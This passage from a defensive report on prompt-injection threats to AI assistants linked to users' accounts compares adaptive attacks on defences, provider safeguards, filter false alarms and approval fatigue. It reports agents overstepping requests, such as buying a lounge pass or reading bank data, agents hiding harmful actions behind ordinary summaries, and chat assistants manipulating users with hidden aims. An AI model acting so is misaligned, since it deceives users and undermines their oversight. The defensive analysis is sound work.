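The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models, attacks and selected cases differ. AttriGuard's apparent gain in utility is nine tasks out of 92. With Llama 3.3 70B, its utility fell from 59.8% to 54.3%.

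He et al. ran the most demanding adaptive test of these defences. Their automated attacker was given details of how each defence worked and which calls it had blocked, and could revise the planted text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. AttriGuard failed in 4 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further failures. An earlier defence called MELON had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases with Gemini, but failed in 82% of them once the attacker could adapt. With only 61 cases, AttriGuard's 4 failures with Gemini are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 to 16%. The test also used a stricter rewriting setting than the main utility tests. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, that setting lowered utility by about three percentage points.

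SIEVE's adaptive test was much easier to pass. The attacker model had SIEVE's scoring rules and a record of the first attempt, but could rewrite the planted text only once.

Against CaMeL and FIDES, an attacker gains little by rewording an order to the planner, because the planner normally doesn't see it. An attacker would do better to get hostile text labelled as trusted, make the reader model extract a false value, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The AgentDojo tests measure none of these well. Yu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for attacks that change a detail, such as an account number, but not the action itself.

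### When the user wants the email obeyed

A request such as "do what my accountant's email asks" is hard for these designs to handle safely. Chang and colleagues point out that an untrusted source may hold information the task needs, so blocking all its influence can make the task fail. CaMeL can't plan for the tasks in the email because it makes its plan before reading the email. FIDES can read the email, but must ask the user about each consequential step or get an endorsement of the whole email.

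More permissive defences do worse on security here. In all 19 successful attacks on SIEVE in AgentLure, the user told the assistant to follow an outside email, event or document whose genuine content the attacker had completely replaced. In one case the user asked for the action item from a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting", and the assistant shared a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE had no original to compare the event with. Liang and colleagues conclude that only independent evidence of what the genuine event contained could have settled whether this one was genuine.

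He and colleagues leave such requests out of their tests if the outside content alone decides what happens. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, including some that only tried to change the assistant's text. SARA's threat model also excludes requests to follow whatever a message contains, but it covers requests in which the user limits the kind of action. A user could therefore ask the assistant to fill in the forms on the accountant's list and save them as drafts, without sending anything or making a payment. A forged list could then produce some wrong forms but could not move money.

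## What providers have deployed and what users are asked to decide

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each protect connected accounts with several defences. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into two kinds. A probabilistic defence, such as a program that screens incoming text for planted instructions, makes attacks less likely to work. A deterministic defence, such as a ban on loading outside images, guarantees that a particular attack fails. Where neither is enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. The other three companies also leave some decisions to the user.

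### Which protections are on by default

| Assistant | On by default | Off until someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Screening of mail and files, removal of suspicious links, a block on outside images, confirmation of some risky actions | Tighter limits on which apps and notifications Gemini can read |
| ChatGPT | Protections against leaks through web addresses; "low-risk" actions go ahead without a prompt | Lockdown Mode; a prompt before every use of an app |
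| Claude (Pro, Max and Team plans) | An automated check on actions, in place of approval prompts | The user's approval of each action |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Screening for planted instructions, user approval before mail goes out, removal of some routes for data to leave | Exclusion of mail from outside the organisation |

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protections in the Gemini row. It also describes how software adds reminders to the model's input to keep the model on the user's task. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also describes rules on how Gemini may chain tools together. Google's staff can change these rules through a central system, which is faster than retraining a model.

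ChatGPT has four permission levels for connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". According to OpenAI, "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. ChatGPT may require the user to confirm higher-risk actions, or may refuse to take them.

Lockdown Mode is much stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026, extended it to personal accounts in June, and considers it unnecessary for most users. It is designed to stop data from leaving, so it would do little about an uploaded file that makes ChatGPT misstate a bill.

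Until autumn 2026, Claude could by default read mail without asking but needed approval to send it, as Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve each email themselves can switch to Manual, or set the mail tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

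When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it kept health conversations, files and memories separate from other chats. ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats in health conversations, but could not use health information in ordinary chats. This protects privacy better than accuracy, since a false note saved during an ordinary chat might still affect a health answer. The separation seems to have loosened since then, because ChatGPT can now use a listed allergy when it suggests a restaurant.

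### Why most of a filter's alarms can be false

The programs that screen mail are classifiers, which developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier scores each new text, and software flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Google catalogues known attacks, generates variations on them, and sets some of these aside to test the retrained classifier.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees receives a million outside emails a month, and ten of them contain planted instructions. The table compares two invented settings:

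| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 1,000 (0.1%) | 50 (0.005%) |
| Share of flagged emails that are attacks | 9 / 1,009 = 0.9% | 6 / 56 = 10.7% |

At the low threshold, the filter correctly passes about 99.9% of harmless emails, but more than 99% of the emails it flags are harmless because harmless emails outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one. If somebody spent two minutes checking each flagged email, finding the nine attacks would take about 34 hours a month.

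The same filter's alarms would be far more reliable during an attack campaign. If 1,000 of the million emails were attacks, the filter would catch 900 and flag 999 harmless emails, so almost half of its alarms would be real. Nobody has published the true rate of attacks in email. The figure of ten in a million is invented, but it is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages.

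The cost of a false alarm depends on what the software does next:

- Gemini leaves the flagged message out of its answer. Google gives the notice as "Some content was excluded for security reasons". The user can still find the message in the inbox, but might miss a deadline by relying on the summary.
- Microsoft Defender quarantines the email, so the recipient may not see it at all. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) says the filter is on by default for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, and tells administrators how to report mistakes and make exceptions. Microsoft (2026) later moved general release from September to October.
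- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, adds a warning to the model's input and carries on. A false alarm costs little, but the protection depends on the model heeding the warning.

### Approving by habit

The largest studies of approval prompts come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions.

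Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

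The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own mail, because they worked in an environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic was also arguing for removing these prompts. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits what people report elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, mostly coding agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge.

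Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to a personal assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day of mail, calendar and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

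| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions when prompted. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

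Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real user might want. Excluding that call, the approval rate was still 60.7% in the group with rules and 32.4% in the group asked to approve every action. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the group with rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask". Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the assistant overstepped without being prompted by a stranger's email.

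### Noticing a manipulated answer

People also have trouble telling when an assistant is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with chat assistants, some of which had hidden aims. Between 75.6% and 86.8% of those who used a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the financial conversations, 13.2% of users of one manipulative assistant and 28.9% of users of the other mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the emotional conversations, 8.1% and 9.7% did, compared with 2.5% of those who used a neutral assistant.

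The researchers didn't ask directly about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. These assistants also manipulated people through conversation. A false line in a mail summary gives the reader less information to judge by, but is easier to check against the original message.

Sometimes the answer contains no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper about a public contest, shows an agent carrying out a harmful action while giving its user an ordinary email summary. The user would have to look at the list of actions to discover the harmful one. Claude's answers link to the emails and events it used, which helps users check doubtful statements, but the links do not show what else the assistant did.

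### What a useful confirmation shows

Suppose a user asks for help with the morning's mail, and the assistant proposes to send a tax return to an address it found in one of the messages. A prompt that asked only "Allow Gmail to send an email?" would be almost useless. The user needs four pieces of information:

| Information | In this example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Send an email now, with no way to undo it | The user wanted a summary, or at most a draft |
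| The recipient | The full address, and the fact that the user has never written to it | A stranger is using the accountant's name |
| The data leaving | The full text of the email and the attached tax return | The attachment has nothing to do with the request |
| The message that prompted it | An email that arrived at 9:12 from an unknown sender | The idea came from someone other than the user |

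According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action. The fourth item is the hardest to provide, but software can at least list the outside messages the assistant read before proposing the action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey of software practitioners. The findings support showing users whether an action can be undone. Participants also cared whether the action matched what they had wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

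The confirmation prompt also has to come from software the model can't control. In *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), Considus, a small developer, describes a mail tool for AI assistants. The assistant is supposed to show the user the exact recipient, subject and text before sending, and then mark the email as confirmed. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", since a misled assistant could mark the email as confirmed without asking the user.

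Considus therefore added a rule that doesn't depend on the model. The tool records where it first saw each address, and refuses to send to one that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. This would stop the assistant from sending the tax return to an address it found in the text of the email, but not from replying to the stranger who wrote, because the tool counts senders as correspondents.

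Spoken confirmations need particular care. In the SafeBreach attacks on phone notifications, users said yes to a harmless question and unknowingly approved a different action. An assistant that asks aloud should state the whole action in the user's language and keep text from messages out of the question.

Users would probably give each prompt more attention if they saw fewer of them. For actions the user can reverse, Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown and a cancel button. This would suit moving an email to another folder, but not sending a tax return.

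### The settings left to users

| Choice | Harm it prevents | Convenience it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can't send, delete or share anything | The user has to send replies and make changes by hand |
| Fewer accounts in one conversation | A message in one account can't expose or alter another | The assistant can't compare mail with the calendar, for example |
| Invitations only from known senders | A stranger can't put text in the calendar | A new client's invitation doesn't appear until the user accepts it |
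| Hidden notification previews | The text of a chat message can't reach the assistant through a notification | The user has to open the app to read it, and the assistant can't read it aloud |
| Regular review of saved memory | A false note stops affecting later answers once the user deletes it | A few minutes each time, and the user has to recognise the note as false |

Read-only access prevents the most damage for an assistant that mainly summarises, but users can easily choose something weaker by mistake. With ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting, the assistant can still propose changes and the user can still approve them. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* explains that permission settings control only when ChatGPT asks for approval, not what the app can access, and that only disconnecting the app removes its access. Considus' tool has a stricter option that never gives the assistant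 the tools for sending mail, so the user can't approve a send by habit.

Read-only access doesn't stop every leak, as EchoLeak showed, and it doesn't prevent a false summary.

The case for connecting fewer accounts has grown stronger as assistants have gained more apps. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) count 122 ChatGPT apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. Apps connected to the same conversation share its context, so content from one can change what the assistant does with another. Claude's users can switch connectors off for a particular chat. Someone could leave the health connector off while sorting mail, then open a new conversation for medical questions. Even one account can give an assistant access to more content than its owner expects. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can read any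 shared mailbox the employee has access to, and these often receive outside mail.

Limiting invitations to known senders is a minor inconvenience for someone who rarely meets new people but a much bigger one for a recruiter. Even with this setting, an assistant that reads the mailbox may see the emailed invitation.

Instead of hiding notification previews, users can revoke the Google and Gemini apps' permission to read notifications. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* explains how. Users still see the previews and lose only the assistant's ability to read them aloud. Kaspersky sells a security app for Android, but this advice doesn't require it.

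Reviewing memories catches a false note only after it has been saved, and one about something dull, such as a preferred supplier, is easy to overlook. OpenAI says some app calls and connected content can block new memories, which reduces the problem without any effort from the user. Turning memory off removes the risk of false notes in later chats, but users must then repeat their preferences.

Organisations, unlike individuals, can stop Copilot from using mail sent from outside the organisation. The feature is in preview and is described in a copy of Microsoft's documentation published by Wombatech. It would have blocked the email used in the EchoLeak attack, but it would also prevent Copilot from summarising customers' emails.

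Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises users to pay attention to content from people they don't know. This advice is hard to follow for someone who sees only the assistant's summary. Measures that don't require the user's attention, such as disconnecting an account, are more reliable.

### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

None of the four companies claims to have solved prompt injection. Gavish writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Microsoft calls it an inherent risk of the way language models work. Anthropic says Auto mode reduces risk for most users but does not eliminate it, and still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to working computer systems.

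OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful. Its *Elevated Risk labels* says that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some features that use the network, but that OpenAI may remove a label once safeguards improve. Until then, OpenAI offers the labelled features outside its standard warranties and tells users to turn them on only if they understand and accept the risk. Few users can judge that risk, since even published attack success rates vary widely between tests.

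In a December 2025 article by David C, the National Cyber Security Centre advised security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also fears a repeat of the decade of breaches that SQL injection caused before better defaults made it rare.

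These statements are about stopping every attack on the model. They do not rule out guarantees about particular outcomes, which David C recommends building. The article includes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could summarise it, but could not search the rest of the mailbox or send anything until it had started afresh. This is stricter than the current defaults in ChatGPT and Claude, and it would prevent many of the tasks people connect their mail for.
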